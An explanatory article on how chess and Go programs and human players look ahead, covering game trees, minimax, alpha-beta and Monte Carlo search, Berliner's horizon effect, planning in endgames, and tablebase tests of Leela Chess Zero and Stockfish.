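# How far ahead game-playing machines and people pursue their goals

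## How a game player's goal, search depth and horizon fit together

In chess, Go and similar board games, each player aims to win but learns only at the end of a long game whether a given move helped. A player that could follow every line of play to its end would need no judgement, because it could pick a move that wins or, failing that, one that draws. No person or computer can do this from the opening position of chess, so every practical player looks some distance ahead and relies on an estimate for the rest. How well the resulting moves serve the goal is a question of alignment, in the narrow sense of agreement between what a player does and the goal it plays for, rather than agreement with human values in general.

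### The game tree

In a game tree, points represent positions and lines represent legal moves. The tree starts at the current position and branches for every legal move, then for every legal reply, and so on until each branch ends in a win, a loss or a draw. One move by one player is a ply, so a move and its reply make two plies. Marsland (1986), in *A Review of Game-Tree Pruning*, traces the word to Arthur Samuel's early work on machine learning.

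The mathematician Shannon (1950) pointed out in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* that, because chess has no dice or hidden cards, every position is either a forced win for White, a forced win for Black, or a draw if neither side errs. This is the position's game-theoretic value. In principle, anyone can compute it by starting from the finished games at the tips of the tree and working backwards. A position takes the highest value among the positions you can move to on your turn, and the lowest value among those your opponent can move to on theirs. This procedure is called minimax because it alternates between taking the maximum and the minimum.

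Searching further ahead is hard because the number of positions grows exponentially with depth. With $W$ legal moves in every position, there are $W^D$ positions $D$ plies ahead. In chess $W$ is about 35, which gives 1,225 positions at two plies, about 1.5 million at four and about 1.8 billion at six. Assuming 30 legal moves per position and a game of 40 moves a side, Shannon estimated that there are 10¹²⁰ lines of play, and that a machine examining one line every microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years. The problem is worse in Go, which has about 250 moves per position and 150 plies per game, against 35 and 80 for chess, according to *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016).

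### What stands at the edge of the search

Shannon's solution was to stop the search after a few plies and score each position reached, using a rule called the evaluation function. His example counts 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, takes off half a point for each weak pawn, adds a tenth of a point for each legal move available, and subtracts the same total for the other side. The king counts 200, more than everything else together, so that checkmate outweighs any other gain. Minimax then runs on these scores as it would on real game results.

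A player with a limited search depth compares moves within its horizon by their actual consequences, such as captures, recaptures and checkmate. At the horizon, it uses a score in place of the objective. The rules of the game guarantee the consequences, but the score is only as good as its connection with winning. Shannon expected his machine to play "brilliantly" up to its limits, giving up its queen without hesitation for a checkmate that fell within the calculation. For anything further off, he wanted the evaluation function to capture features of a position, such as pawn structure, whose effects last beyond the moves the machine calculates. He also warned that the score means little in the middle of an exchange, since it puts White a whole queen ahead if White has captured a queen and Black has not yet recaptured.

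People may work in a similar way. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026) describes a model in which a person plans forward to some depth, then uses values learned from past experience in place of planning further.

### A tree small enough to work by hand

Suppose a chess player in a winning position is choosing between two moves. "Grab" takes an undefended pawn with the queen. "Wait" is a quiet move that prepares to capture a rook with a knight. The opponent has two sensible replies to each move, and the evaluation function counts only material, using Shannon's piece values.

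| Line of play | Score at depth 2 | Score at depth 4 | Result with perfect play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grab; opponent shuts in the queen | +1 | −5 | loss |
| Grab; opponent plays elsewhere | +1 | +1 | win |
| Wait; opponent guards the rook | 0 | +2 | win |
| Wait; opponent saves the rook but leaves a bishop loose | 0 | +3 | win |

At depth 2, the search ends right after the opponent's reply. By then, Grab has won a pawn whatever the reply, so it scores +1. Wait has won nothing and scores 0, so the player chooses Grab.

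At depth 4 the search covers one more move by each side. If the opponent answers grab by shutting in the queen, the player's best option is to trade it for a knight, for a total of +1 +3 −9 = −5. Ignoring the danger loses the queen for nothing and leaves −8. The opponent will choose to shut in the queen, so grab is now worth −5. After wait, the knight takes the guarded rook and the opponent recaptures, for a total of +5 −3 = +2. The opponent's other reply would be worse for the opponent, so wait is worth +2 and the player chooses it.

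Both searches use the same evaluation function and the same rule for choosing a move, and differ only in depth. The two-ply player throws away a won game by correctly maximising the quantity it measures. Errors that come from stopping the search where the evaluation misses what happens next are called the horizon effect.

Searching deeper does not by itself guarantee the right choice. A score of +2 is not a win, and the four-ply player is right because the score and the true result happen to agree in this tree. In *Learning to Play*, a textbook on game-playing programs, Plaat (2026) describes search pathology, in which deeper minimax searches give worse answers because repeatedly picking the maximum also picks out estimates that are too high by accident. He adds that this seldom occurs in practice.

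A better scoring rule can correct this mistake just as two more plies of search would. If the score again includes Shannon's tenth of a point per legal move, and shutting in the queen removes fifteen legal moves, then, other things equal, grabbing now scores 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 at depth 2, so the two-ply player waits.

### How programs search further

Alpha-beta search gives the same answer as minimax with less work. Suppose the earlier four-ply search examines wait first and finds that it scores +2. When the program then examines grab, it finds that the reply that shuts in the queen yields −5. Since the opponent can hold grab to −5 or less, grab cannot beat wait, and the program skips the other reply. The method is named after the two bounds it tracks: alpha, the score the player can already secure, and beta, the score to which the opponent can already limit the player. If the program always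 examines the best moves first, Marsland notes, it needs to score only $W^{\lceil D/2\rceil}+W^{\lfloor D/2\rfloor}-1$ positions. With 35 moves per position ($W$) and four plies ($D$), that is 2,449 instead of 1,500,625. In this ideal case, a program can look about twice as far ahead for the same effort, though it still needs an evaluation function to score the positions where it stops.

Monte Carlo tree search grows its tree unevenly. In the version that Plaat sets out, the program repeats four steps thousands of times: it walks down the tree by a selection rule, adds a new position, plays the game out from there with random or nearly random moves, and records the result at every position it passed through. A common selection rule picks the move with the highest value of

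$$\frac{w}{n}+C\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n}},$$

where $w$ is the number of wins recorded for the move, $n$ the number of times the program has tried it, $N$ the number of visits to the position before it, and $C$ a constant. The left-hand term favours moves that have done well and the right-hand term favours moves with few trials. At the end the program plays the move it has tried most often. The recorded values are averages, where minimax would keep only the best reply, but with unlimited repetitions they converge on the minimax value. Short of that, the horizon is ragged: far off under promising moves, close under the rest. Grab could look good to such a program for quite a while, because most random replies fail to shut in the queen.

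Neural networks can improve both the choice of lines to search and the estimate at the end of each line. A policy network assigns each legal move a probability, which narrows the search to a few candidates. A value network estimates the likely result from a position, which lets the search stop early. AlphaGo, the Go program that Silver and colleagues built at Google DeepMind, combined both networks with Monte Carlo tree search. It played best when it gave equal weight to the value network's estimate and the results of games played out from the position. The team trained the value network to predict the winner from 30 million positions, taken from games the program had played against itself. Its estimate is closer to the goal of winning than a count of pawns is, but it reflects play between two imperfect copies of the program. A position that would lose against perfect play can therefore score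 well if neither copy can exploit it.

The successor program AlphaZero has one network for both jobs. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that it examined 80 thousand chess positions per second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish, then a leading alpha-beta program, and lost none of their 100 games. The paper suggests that averaging over many positions tends to cancel the network's errors at the edge of the search, while minimax carries the largest error up to the move being chosen. The number of positions a player examines is therefore a poor guide to how well its moves serve its goal.

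### Measuring how well moves serve the objective

The most direct measure is the rate of mistakes that change the result. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) counts a move as an error if it worsens the game-theoretic value for the player who makes it, for example by turning a win into a draw or a draw into a loss. This requires knowing the true value, which in chess limits the measure to positions with only a few pieces left, where computers have already worked out every result. A strong program's scores are no substitute, because they may rank one move above another when both lead to the same result, and it is then hard to call the lower-ranked move a mistake. Lost positions are excluded, since no move can make them worse. The measure also ignores difficulty, so a move that keeps the draw is not an error even if it spares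 the opponent a hard problem.

Playing strength covers whole games, solved or not. The usual scale is the Elo rating, on which the difference between two players predicts their expected score, with a win as 1 and a draw as one half:

$$\text{expected score}=\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}},$$

where $d$ is the rating difference in points. A lead of 400 points means an expected score of about 0.91, and a lead of 230 points about 0.79. Ratings depend on the opposition, however. If nobody in the pool can shut in the queen, the pawn-grabber's rating will not suffer.

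Researchers cannot observe a player's planning directly, so they have to infer how far ahead the player looks. The main method, according to Kuperwajs and colleagues, is to model the player with a search procedure and an evaluation function, then check how closely the model predicts the player's choices. In the small tree, a single grab favours a two-ply model over a four-ply one. Positions where both models choose the same move do not help distinguish between the two depths. Even a model that predicts choices well may not describe how the player makes them. Their review reports arguments that behaviour that looks like planning in one common laboratory task could come from a sophisticated form of learned habit.

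The measures can rate the same move differently. Grab is a result-changing mistake whatever happens afterwards, but it loses points only if the opponent finds the right reply. It would be just as useful as evidence about search depth if it had won.

### Search depth, discounting and the length of the task

Writers on games and machine learning use "horizon" for at least three different limits. The first is search depth, the number of plies a player examines before it stops and estimates the position's value. The second comes from discounting. Many learning systems multiply a reward by a discount factor, a number below 1, for every step of delay, so that distant rewards hardly count. A player that discounts steeply may take a pawn now even though it foresees losing its queen later. The third is the length of the task, such as the about 80 plies of a chess game, which doesn't depend on how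 far ahead the player looks. Search depth and discounting can each set a player's planning horizon, the distance beyond which consequences no longer affect its choice. The length of the task only determines how much of the game lies beyond that horizon.

A long task does not always need a deep search. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, mapped every state of 155 video games and grid puzzles, shortened to between 10 and 200 steps. In about two-thirds of them, an agent could play perfectly by looking one step ahead, provided it scored each action by the average reward that random play would collect afterwards. Such an agent still takes later consequences into account, because the score includes later rewards. These tasks had no opponent, though. A chess opponent looks for the one reply that refutes a move,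 and an average over random replies gives that reply very little weight.

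## Chess programs of the 1970s that searched five plies ahead

The strongest chess programs of the early 1970s looked about five plies ahead, and their progress had stalled. MIT's Mac Hack had reached Class C in human tournaments in the late 1960s, a little below the median for tournament players, and no program had held a rating above that class since. Hans Berliner, a former world champion of correspondence chess, blamed the programs' design, not just slow computers. His doctoral thesis, *Chess as Problem Solving* (Berliner, 1974), opens with a chapter of positions that such programs would misplay. Most of that chapter had appeared a year earlier in a conference paper, *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* (Berliner, 1973). Berliner predicted in its abstract that nobody could extend programs of this type to play at Master level.

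### What the evaluation cannot detect

A program scores a position entirely at the moment its search stops there, and afterward it has only that score to judge the position by. In Berliner's words, "anything that is not detectable at evaluation time does not exist" for the program.

His simplest case is the half-finished exchange Shannon had warned about. White is behind in material and can take a rook with the queen, but Black can then take the queen. A one-ply program that just counts pieces takes the rook, because that makes the material level.

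Sometimes the score is wrong even in a quiet position. In another of Berliner's positions, White has one pawn that Black cannot stop from becoming a queen. Black has three passed pawns (pawns that no enemy pawn can block or capture), but they are too far from promotion to save the game. Berliner was sure that every program at the time would refuse a draw as Black, because three passed pawns score more than one. A rule comparing the pawn's and king's distances from the promotion square would correct the score here. But if Black's pawns were three squares further forward, the program would have to search the race to its end to determine the winner.

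The usual fix for the queen-takes-rook mistake was a quiescence search. When the regular search reaches its limit, the program continues with captures alone until the position is quiet, meaning that no remaining capture would improve the score for the side making it. The program uses the evaluation function only then. This fix is sensible, but it means that the program considers every kind of move up to the limit and only captures past it. Berliner's main discovery was that a program can sometimes push an event past the limit, from the part of the search that would detect it into the part that will not.

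### The trapped bishop

In Berliner's best-known example, White has a bishop on a4 and a pawn on e4. Black has pawns on b5, c5 and d6, a bishop on d7 and a knight on f6. The pawn on b5 attacks White's bishop. If the bishop retreats to b3, Black traps it by pushing the c-pawn to c4. Any club player would see that the bishop is lost and try to get as much as possible for it. The program searches three plies and then any captures that follow.

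The program first tries the retreat, 1.Bb3. Black answers 1...c4, and White makes a move on the third ply, which ends the regular search. The quiescence search then finds that Black can take the bishop, and counts it as lost. If White's move on the third ply is 2.Bxc4, White appears to have won a pawn, but the quiescence search finds the recapture 2...bxc4 and so evaluates this line correctly too.

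Then the program tries 1.e5, attacking the knight. If Black takes the bishop, 2.exf6 wins the knight in return, so the program takes 1...dxe5 as Black's best reply and continues 2.Bb3, the third ply. Black could now trap the bishop with 2...c4, as before, but the quiescence search skips this pawn push because it is not a capture. No capture wins the bishop, so the program records the loss of only one pawn and plays 1.e5.

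After 1.Bb3, the full search finds the quiet move ...c4 on ply two, and the quiescence search finds the capture of the bishop on ply four. Playing 1.e5 dxe5 first delays both moves by two plies. The program then misses ...c4, because it considers only captures on ply four, and so it never reaches the capture of the bishop on ply six.

Once Black has taken the pawn, the program searches again from the new position and finds that the bishop is still in trouble. It then finds another diversion, 2.Rxd7 Nxd7 3.Bb3. This gives up a rook for a bishop, a loss of two points on Shannon's scale, and again pushes ...c4 just past the search limit. White has now lost three points from the pawn and the exchange, as much as the bishop is worth, and Black still wins the bishop. Berliner had watched programs do this for five or six moves in a row, turning a position where they were well ahead into a hopeless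 one.

He called this the negative horizon effect: the program gives up material or position to delay a loss it cannot prevent, because it cannot distinguish a loss delayed past the horizon from one averted. This can lose the game even when the threatened piece hardly matters. The chess journalist Frederic Friedel tested home chess computers in 1983, and *Darkness on the Horizon (1)* (Friedel, 2020) reprints a position in which Black wins easily by letting a rook go. Many programs tried to save the rook by putting pawns in front of the attacking bishop (1...f6 2.Bxf6 e5 3.Bxe5 d4 4.Bxd4 c3 5.Bxc3), which leads to a draw. In a second position, from *Darkness on the Horizon (2)* (Friedel, 2020), Black could win by bringing up the king and pushing a pawn, but several programs gave away all six pawns, one after another, to delay a single white pawn and ended up facing checkmate.

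### Gains taken too early

Berliner was more interested in the reverse error, the positive horizon effect, because earlier writers had largely overlooked it. In this error, a program takes a gain within its search horizon even though a better version of the same gain lies beyond it.

In Berliner's example, White has a pawn on d6, two squares from promotion, with a bishop and a knight to help it. Black's knight guards d7. A three-ply search finds 1.d7. If Black ignores the pawn, it becomes a queen, so Black has to play 1...Nxd7, and White recaptures with 2.Nxd7. White has won a knight for a pawn, which the program counts as a satisfactory gain of two points. But White now has to force checkmate with only a bishop and a knight, which Berliner calls a formidable task.

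White had a much better plan. The bishop goes to e5 and then d4, which Black cannot prevent, and the pawn then becomes a queen before Black can give up the knight for it. Promoting the pawn gains eight points on Shannon's scale, but the three-ply search cannot find that gain, so it takes two points instead. Berliner compares the pawn to money in the bank, which a sensible owner would leave there until he had considered every way to spend it.

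A program that searches five plies ahead gives full weight to a gain on the fifth ply and none to a gain on the sixth, so a slightly deeper search can reverse its choice. From outside this looks like impatience, but the program does not discount later rewards within those five plies as an impatient player would.

Some of the gains are illusory. In another position White would like a knight on e5, but Black can drive it away at once by moving a pawn to d6. A five-ply program finds a line in which White exchanges a pair of pawns, then a pair of rooks, which takes four plies, and puts the knight on e5 on the fifth. The search stops before Black's pawn move on the sixth ply, so the program makes the first exchange, which it can't take back, for an outpost that will last one move.

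Berliner thought the two kinds of error needed different cures. The negative effect and the false gains occur because the rules change at the search limit, so in principle a program could avoid them by using one set of rules throughout. Taking a real gain too early comes from a lack of knowledge. He said that nobody could blame a five-ply search for missing the right way to promote the d-pawn, but that a program could have a rule to check, whenever it finds a promotable pawn, what the opponent can be made to give up for it. In this position it might have been enough to notice that White can attack the knight.

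### Quiescence search and extensions

Programmers already had a patch for the trapped bishop. Mac Hack, written mainly by Richard Greenblatt, extended any new best line by another two plies before accepting it, and the Northwestern University group's program did the same. After 1.e5 dxe5 2.Bb3, the extra plies are 2...c4 and a white reply. The quiescence search then finds the capture of the bishop, and the program rejects the line.

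Berliner objected that this catches only threats that need a single quiet move of preparation. If Black needs two, the program misses the loss again. He thought few people had noticed because programs were still so weak that two-move threats rarely decided their games. He claimed more generally that searching deeper does not remove the fault, since it is easy to construct an example for any given depth.

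The bishop position supports this, with a qualification. A five-ply program finds that 1.e5 doesn't save the bishop, because ...c4 now falls within its full search. It could still push the loss beyond its search by combining both diversions in the line 1.e5 dxe5 2.Rxd7 Nxd7 3.Bb3, which again ends just before ...c4. But that line gives up three points, no less than the bishop is worth, so the program has no reason to prefer it. In positions where every delay gives up material, a program that searches deeper must give up more to hide a loss, so the fault remains but does less damage.

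If a threatened piece is valuable enough, delaying its loss can stay worthwhile for many moves. Marsland's *Computer Chess and Search* (1991) gives an example based on a study by Hermann Kaindl, and the Chessprogramming wiki's *Horizon Effect* page shows the full position. Black's queen on g7 stands on a long diagonal between its own king on h8 and a white bishop on a1, so it cannot leave the diagonal without exposing the king. Black can push pawns into the bishop's path on b2, c3, d4 and e5, and the bishop takes them one by one, which fills eight plies. An eight-ply search with a simple quiescence search may score the position as if Black had saved the queen by giving up four pawns, even though White is about to take the queen.

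The problem is worse with checks, because a program can give them without losing material. A player in check has to respond before doing anything else, even capturing a queen. Hyatt (2006), a chess programmer writing on a computer-chess forum, describes a program whose queen is trapped and which keeps giving check until the search runs out of depth, so the search never reaches the capture of the queen. A check extension addresses this by searching one ply deeper along a line for each check in it, so that checks no longer use up the available depth. Singular extensions, which the developers of Deep Thought introduced in 1988, similarly deepen the search only along lines where one move is much better than all the others, because an error about that move would change the evaluation.

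In 1991, Marsland still called the horizon effect an unresolved defect and wrote that every program showed it, although programs with more knowledgeable quiescence searches showed it less. The usual quiescence search handled forks and threats of checkmate poorly. Programmers also disagreed about how much attention the effect deserved. In a 1998 exchange on the Chessprogramming wiki's page, one side said that little could be done except to get faster. Amir Ban, another chess programmer, replied that exposure to horizon effects usually limits a program's strength more than its search depth does, and that searching deeper across the board is a poor way to reduce that exposure.

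Berliner's own remedy for the horizon effect was to drop the fixed depth entirely. He thought a program should stop searching a line only when every term in its evaluation function had settled, whether it concerned material, an open file or a bishop shut in by its own pawns. If a term could still change by force, the program should generate moves to find out. He accepted that time limits would leave some errors, but expected them to be far smaller than those the horizon effect was causing.

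This would take perhaps ten times as much work on each position, and Berliner reckoned that a program could then search a tree of about 5,000 positions. To reach 14 plies within that limit, it could follow fewer than two moves per position on average, while the leading programs followed five or six. His program CAPS-II, the main product of the thesis, came fairly close, averaging between 1.5 and 3 moves and regularly looking ten plies ahead. It solved some deep tactical problems that defeated other programs. But a selective search that avoids errors at the horizon makes others by leaving moves out, and CAPS-II failed some problems that a shallow search of every move would have solved. Berliner admitted that it did not play a good complete game.

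### The king march

Berliner argues for long-range plans using an endgame of kings and pawns. White has a pawn on f6 that threatens to promote, so Black's king must stay close enough to stop it. The other pawns block one another. White can win by moving its king around the left-hand end of the pawns, through a3, and attacking Black's pawns from behind.

A five-ply program finds only that pushing the pawn to f7 loses it to ...Ke7. No other line wins or loses material within five plies, so the choice depends on the smaller terms of the evaluation function. One of these gives a higher score for a king near the centre, so the program plays 1.Ke3. On its next turn, the king is already on the best square the program can find, and every move lowers the score. Because it has to move, it puts the king back on d2 or f3, presumably to return later. Berliner compares this to a climber who always walks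 uphill and has reached the top of a small hill.

White is still winning after 1.Ke3 and after the king steps back, so neither move is a mistake that changes the result. But if the game continues like this, it will be a draw. A measure that checks moves one at a time for result-changing mistakes would give the program a perfect score even though it fails to win.

Berliner suggested dividing the work between a tactical search and a strategic part of the program. The tactical search would first establish that there was nothing to gain by force. The strategic part would then look for better squares for the pieces, rating each square by what the piece could do there. It would find that no pawns defend Black's e-pawn and g-pawn, and that a white king nearby could attack them. To find a route, it would move White's king around the board while ignoring Black's moves. That search takes little computation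 and finds the path through a3. The program would still have to determine whether the plan wins. Berliner notes that the same position is a draw with a white pawn on b4 and a black one on b5.

In 1989 John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, gave the position to some of the programs entered in the Sixth World Computer Chess Championship in Edmonton. He reports in *The Fruitfly on the Fly* (McCarthy, 1989) that all of them succeeded, in between three and twenty seconds. They searched far enough ahead to reach the win of a pawn, without using a strategic module or making a plan.

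The position made the programs' search easier. A transposition table stores the results for positions that a program has already searched, so the program doesn't search them again when a different order of moves reaches them. In this endgame only the two kings and the pawn on f6 can move. While the pawn stays where it is, there are fewer than 64 × 64 = 4,096 ways to place the kings, so the number of distinct positions soon stops growing with depth even though the number of lines grows exponentially. The retest therefore shows that a program could solve Berliner's example without a plan. It is much weaker evidence that programs could do without plans in a crowded position, and McCarthy himself thought that Berliner's complaint about a lack of global ideas still held.

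According to McCarthy, people solve the problem differently. The player first forms the goal of going round the pawns and capturing the one on e6. Black's king has to stop the f-pawn, so it is confined to eight squares: d7, d8, e8, f7, f8, g8, h7 and h8. It cannot interfere with the White king's walk to c5 from any of them, so the player can ignore Black's individual moves until White arrives. White's king needs five moves to reach c5, at most three more to reach d6, and then at most two to take the pawn. The whole plan therefore takes at most ten moves, or 19 plies counting Black's replies.

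McCarthy drew this as a very small tree. One branch covers White's whole walk to c5 while Black's king moves among the eight squares, and a side branch covers what happens if Black's king leaves them and the f-pawn runs. He adds that if White's king started on h3, the plan would take 14 moves and a person would find it no harder. A longer walk does not require longer reasoning. *Making Computer Chess More Scientific* (McCarthy, 1989), a companion note from the same year, put the gap in efficiency between human search and brute force at factors of thousands or even millions.

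The human method also has a weakness, because it works only if Black's replies really are irrelevant. McCarthy's player proves that they are by checking the eight squares. A player who merely assumed it could follow a ten-move plan consistently and lose to a reply they had never considered.

### Playing for good conditions

Most of the time a chess player cannot make a plan like this one. Instead, players try to reach positions that are generally good, with active pieces and a safe king, and trust that opportunities will follow. One name for this is condition-directedness, which means improving the situation without aiming at a particular end or path. People often do the same outside chess, for instance when they exercise to be fit with no race in mind.

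The difference is one of degree. Even in the middle of a game a player may have a specific aim, such as driving an enemy knight off e4, and near the end may know which corner the opposing king has to go to. An evaluation function expresses condition-directedness as a formula. It can guide a program towards a win too far ahead for any search to reach, provided that better conditions keep leading towards that win. In the case of the king on e3, they stopped doing so. The program had reached the best condition on its list, and nothing on the list would make it move the king to a3.

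An earlier program had dealt with this difficulty in three small endgames. McCarthy describes the 1968 thesis of his student Barbara Huberman, later Barbara Liskov, whose program could force checkmate with a rook, with two bishops, or with the bishop and knight that the greedy program in Berliner's pawn example would be left with. It used definitions from chess books of when one position is better than another, rather than giving each position a score. It searched for a way to force a better position whatever the opponent replied, then searched again from that position. No single search had to extend all the way to checkmate, because each one ended closer to it. The method works only if the search can always find a way to force a better position until it reaches checkmate. Huberman had definitions that made this possible for those three endings, but not for chess in general.

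Jonathan Schaeffer, a computer scientist who also worked on the Canadian program Phoenix, took up long-range planning for ordinary chess with Planner in 1983. One attraction of combining a plan with a search is that the plan can require little computation. A program has to evaluate the many positions at its horizon quickly, but there is only one position at the root of the tree. Marsland points out that a program has time to analyse that position at length, and could even rank the available moves by how well they fit a long-range plan. The search gives many moves equal scores, so the ranking would often affect the choice. In Berliner's endgame, for example, no king move wins material within five plies, but a preference for moves towards a3 would be enough to start the king moving there.

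### Opponents who knew where the horizon was

A person playing one of these machines could exploit the horizon effect. Friedel describes a position he used in 1983 against the CC Sensory 9, a popular chess computer, on one of its lower levels. White has a king and a bishop. Black has a king, two advanced pawns and a knight on h1. White can take the knight at once, but this loses because Black's king then moves to d4 and supports the pawns.

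Friedel played 1.Kf3 instead, declining the knight. Against a person this is a nonsensical move. The winning reply was 1...Ke5, but the computer found that White could then go back with 2.Kg2 and win the knight. It chose 1...c4, giving up a pawn to push that loss past its horizon. White took the pawn. The computer then played ...Ke5, and Friedel moved his bishop to g8 so that the computer would again find the threat to the knight. It responded by giving up its other pawn with ...b3. With both pawns gone, the game was a draw.

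White drew the game by threatening the knight without capturing it. If White had captured at once, the computer would have had nothing to save and would have won easily. The king also had to be at the right distance. If it had stayed on g2, next to the knight, the computer would have found too early that the knight was lost, given it up and gone on to win. Friedel had worked out roughly how far ahead the program searched, and he kept the loss of the knight close to that limit.

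The same weakness could produce an excellent move by accident. Friedel gave one of the best table-top computers of the time a composed problem by Leonid Kubbel. White appears lost but can win by first sacrificing a knight on c6. After about an hour and a half, the computer chose the sacrifice. Friedel was deeply impressed, because the sacrifice depends on a checkmate eleven plies away, further than machines could then search. Then one of his readers, Timm Deeg, moved White's king and knight to other squares and showed that the computer had not found the checkmate. It was giving up the knight to delay the promotion of Black's pawn. When Friedel let it run all night, it went back to a losing king move.

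A single good move is thus poor evidence of foresight. Deeg's test, which involves changing the position to remove the long-range reason for the move and checking whether the program still plays it, is better. The overnight result shows that more search does not always mean better play. In this case, the extra depth exposed the false reason for the right move without reaching the true one.

Such tricks had mostly stopped working by 2020. Friedel wrote then that any program would find the knight sacrifice in a second or two and go on to search 30 to 40 plies deep. He tried to recreate his old traps for readers by limiting a modern engine to a tenth or a thousandth of a second per move, but it still won easily in some positions.

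### Which of Berliner's claims survived

Berliner's prediction that such programs would never reach Master level failed within a decade. Belle, a program with special-purpose hardware by Ken Thompson and Joe Condon, earned a US Master rating in 1983. This won it a $5,000 prize from a fund that Marsland lists as administered by Berliner himself. In August 1989 Deep Thought's developers collected the same fund's $10,000 prize for the first program to reach 2500, a rating at which players can reasonably hope to become grandmasters. All these programs still faced the exponential growth in computation on which Berliner had based his prediction. He later led the team behind Hitech, one of the strongest machines that relied on fast hardware.

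He estimated, reasonably, that each additional two plies took about 20 times as long, so that going from 5 plies to 15 would take 20⁵, or 3.2 million, times the work. He also believed that a master has to look 14 or more plies ahead at least once a game, citing a 19-ply combination that a former world champion had found while playing 20 games at once. The conclusion seems to follow from these two figures. But computers became much faster, transposition tables and better move ordering reduced the work, and programs were able to beat masters without matching their longest calculations. They probably made up for missing an occasional deep combination by rarely missing anything shallow. Marsland considered Belle's 1980 play-off victory over Chaos, a more selective program, perhaps the best evidence up to then that deeper search more than compensates for a lack of knowledge.

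Berliner was closer to the truth about selectivity. No engine reaches 30 plies in a middlegame by examining every move. With 35 legal moves per position, even a perfectly ordered alpha-beta search would have to score about 3 × 10²³ positions, which would take some 90 million years at 100 million positions a second. An engine that reports such a depth has skipped most moves or examined them only briefly, and has followed a few lines much further than the rest. Berliner had called for this kind of uneven search tree, but he expected it to require a detailed representation of chess knowledge, whereas programmers mostly achieved it with general search rules and fast machines.

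Berliner's diagnosis has held up best. Any search that stops early will miss whatever its evaluation fails to detect, and in 2006, more than three decades after Berliner described the horizon effect, Hyatt still considered it impossible to eliminate, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's page. Berliner's claim that a deeper search does not cure the effect is also correct, in the sense that it can still occur in some positions. But the claim was misleading as a guide to building a strong player, because the positions in which the effect does harm become rarer as the search deepens, and a program wins by making mistakes less often than its opponent.

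Chess programs became far stronger than any human without learning to reason as McCarthy's player does about the king march, so winning at chess did not require that kind of planning. It still helps in some positions. Around 2009 a reader of Friedel's had Deep Rybka 3, a leading engine of the time, analyse a drawing study by J. Hasek for 36 hours, and it did not find the first move. In 2020 Friedel still considered the study a challenge for engines. A person who has understood it can hold the draw by following one precise strategy against an engine that may never evaluate the position as a draw.

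## Chess endgames where the correct result is known

Researchers rely on endgame tablebases to count the mistakes that change the result of a chess game. These databases hold the exact result of every position with up to seven pieces, including the kings. Researchers can test an engine on millions of these positions, then repeat the test with more search to see how many of its mistakes came from not looking far enough ahead.

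### How computers build a tablebase

A tablebase program works backwards from checkmate. For king and rook against king, the program lists every legal arrangement of the three pieces, with each side to move, and marks every position where the player to move is checkmated as lost. Next it marks every position from which a player can move to one of these as won. Then it marks a position as lost if every move the player can make leads to a win for the opponent. It repeats the last two steps until it finds no new positions to mark. The remaining positions are draws, because neither side can force checkmate from them. Captures and promotions lead to other sets of pieces, so programmers solve the smallest sets first.

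Endgame tables apply minimax to the whole tree, as Shannon described in principle, so they have no horizon and need no evaluation function. Each pass in building a table reaches positions one ply further from checkmate, so the table can also record how long a win takes if both sides play their best. Size limits these tables. *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque's 2021 master's thesis at the University of Alberta, reports that king, queen and rook against king and queen has about 122 million different legal positions and that its longest win takes 131 plies. *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play*, a talk by Haque, Husna and colleagues, describes the tables for eight pieces as still under construction.

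### Leela Chess Zero against perfect play

The thesis and a shorter paper of the same title (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2022) test Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that follows AlphaZero's design. Volunteers donate computer time to train it, and by 2020 it had passed AlphaZero's published strength in chess.

The researchers used three three-piece endings and six four-piece endings in which each side has a king and one other piece. They included every legal position in which the choice of move could affect the result, counting mirror images as one. This left 54,031 positions with three pieces and 20.6 million with four. For five pieces, Haque sampled 1% of the queen-and-rook ending above and kept 830,716 positions. The engine played one move in each position, and the researchers counted mistakes that changed the result, as Anderson and colleagues had. A slow winning move counted as correct,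 even if the engine would never have gone on to win.

The study compared two versions of Leela's network. The strong one was rated 3062 in games against other versions and was the best of its series up to May 2021. The weak one, rated 1717, had been updated only 60 times since starting from random play. Each network first chose moves without search, playing the move its policy output rated highest. It then used Monte Carlo tree search with 400, 800 or 1,600 simulations per move, where a simulation is one pass down the tree that normally adds one position. The table combines the results for the six four-piece endings.

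| Simulations per move | Weak network, four pieces | Strong network, four pieces | Strong network, five pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,061,880 (10.0%) | 47,581 (0.23%) | 1.86% |
| 400 | 171,936 (0.83%) | 714 (0.0035%) | 0.086% |
| 800 | 115,659 (0.56%) | 249 (0.0012%) | 0.052% |
| 1,600 | 79,991 (0.39%) | 89 (0.0004%) | 0.028% |

With three pieces the strong network made five mistakes without search and none with 400 simulations.

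Search reduced mistakes in every column, but network quality mattered more. The strong network made fewer mistakes without search than the weak one made with 1,600 simulations. Search also helped the strong network more, with 400 simulations cutting its mistakes by a factor of 67, compared with 12 for the weak network. Of the 89 mistakes that remained with the most simulations, 78 came from two endings, pawn against pawn and pawn against rook.

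The large jump from four pieces to five may be misleading, since it compares an average over six endings with a single ending that Haque chose partly for its difficulty. The searches were also tiny. AlphaZero would get through 1,600 positions in about a fiftieth of a second, and an engine with tournament time would make fewer mistakes in the same positions. The rates are for version 0.27 of Leela with a network from 2021.

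### Stockfish on the same kind of test

Sadmine, Husna and Müller, in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, ran a similar comparison in 2023 with Stockfish 15.1 and a newer Leela, version 0.29. They covered 17 endings, again using a 1% sample for those with five pieces. Without search, Stockfish made mistakes in 1.47% of won positions and 1.67% of drawn ones, while Leela made them in 1.32% of won positions and 1.07% of drawn ones. Leela did better in most four-piece endings and Stockfish in most five-piece ones. The researchers then let both engines search 400 positions per move in four-piece endings where the gap had been large. Both made far fewer mistakes, and Leela stayed ahead by a smaller margin.

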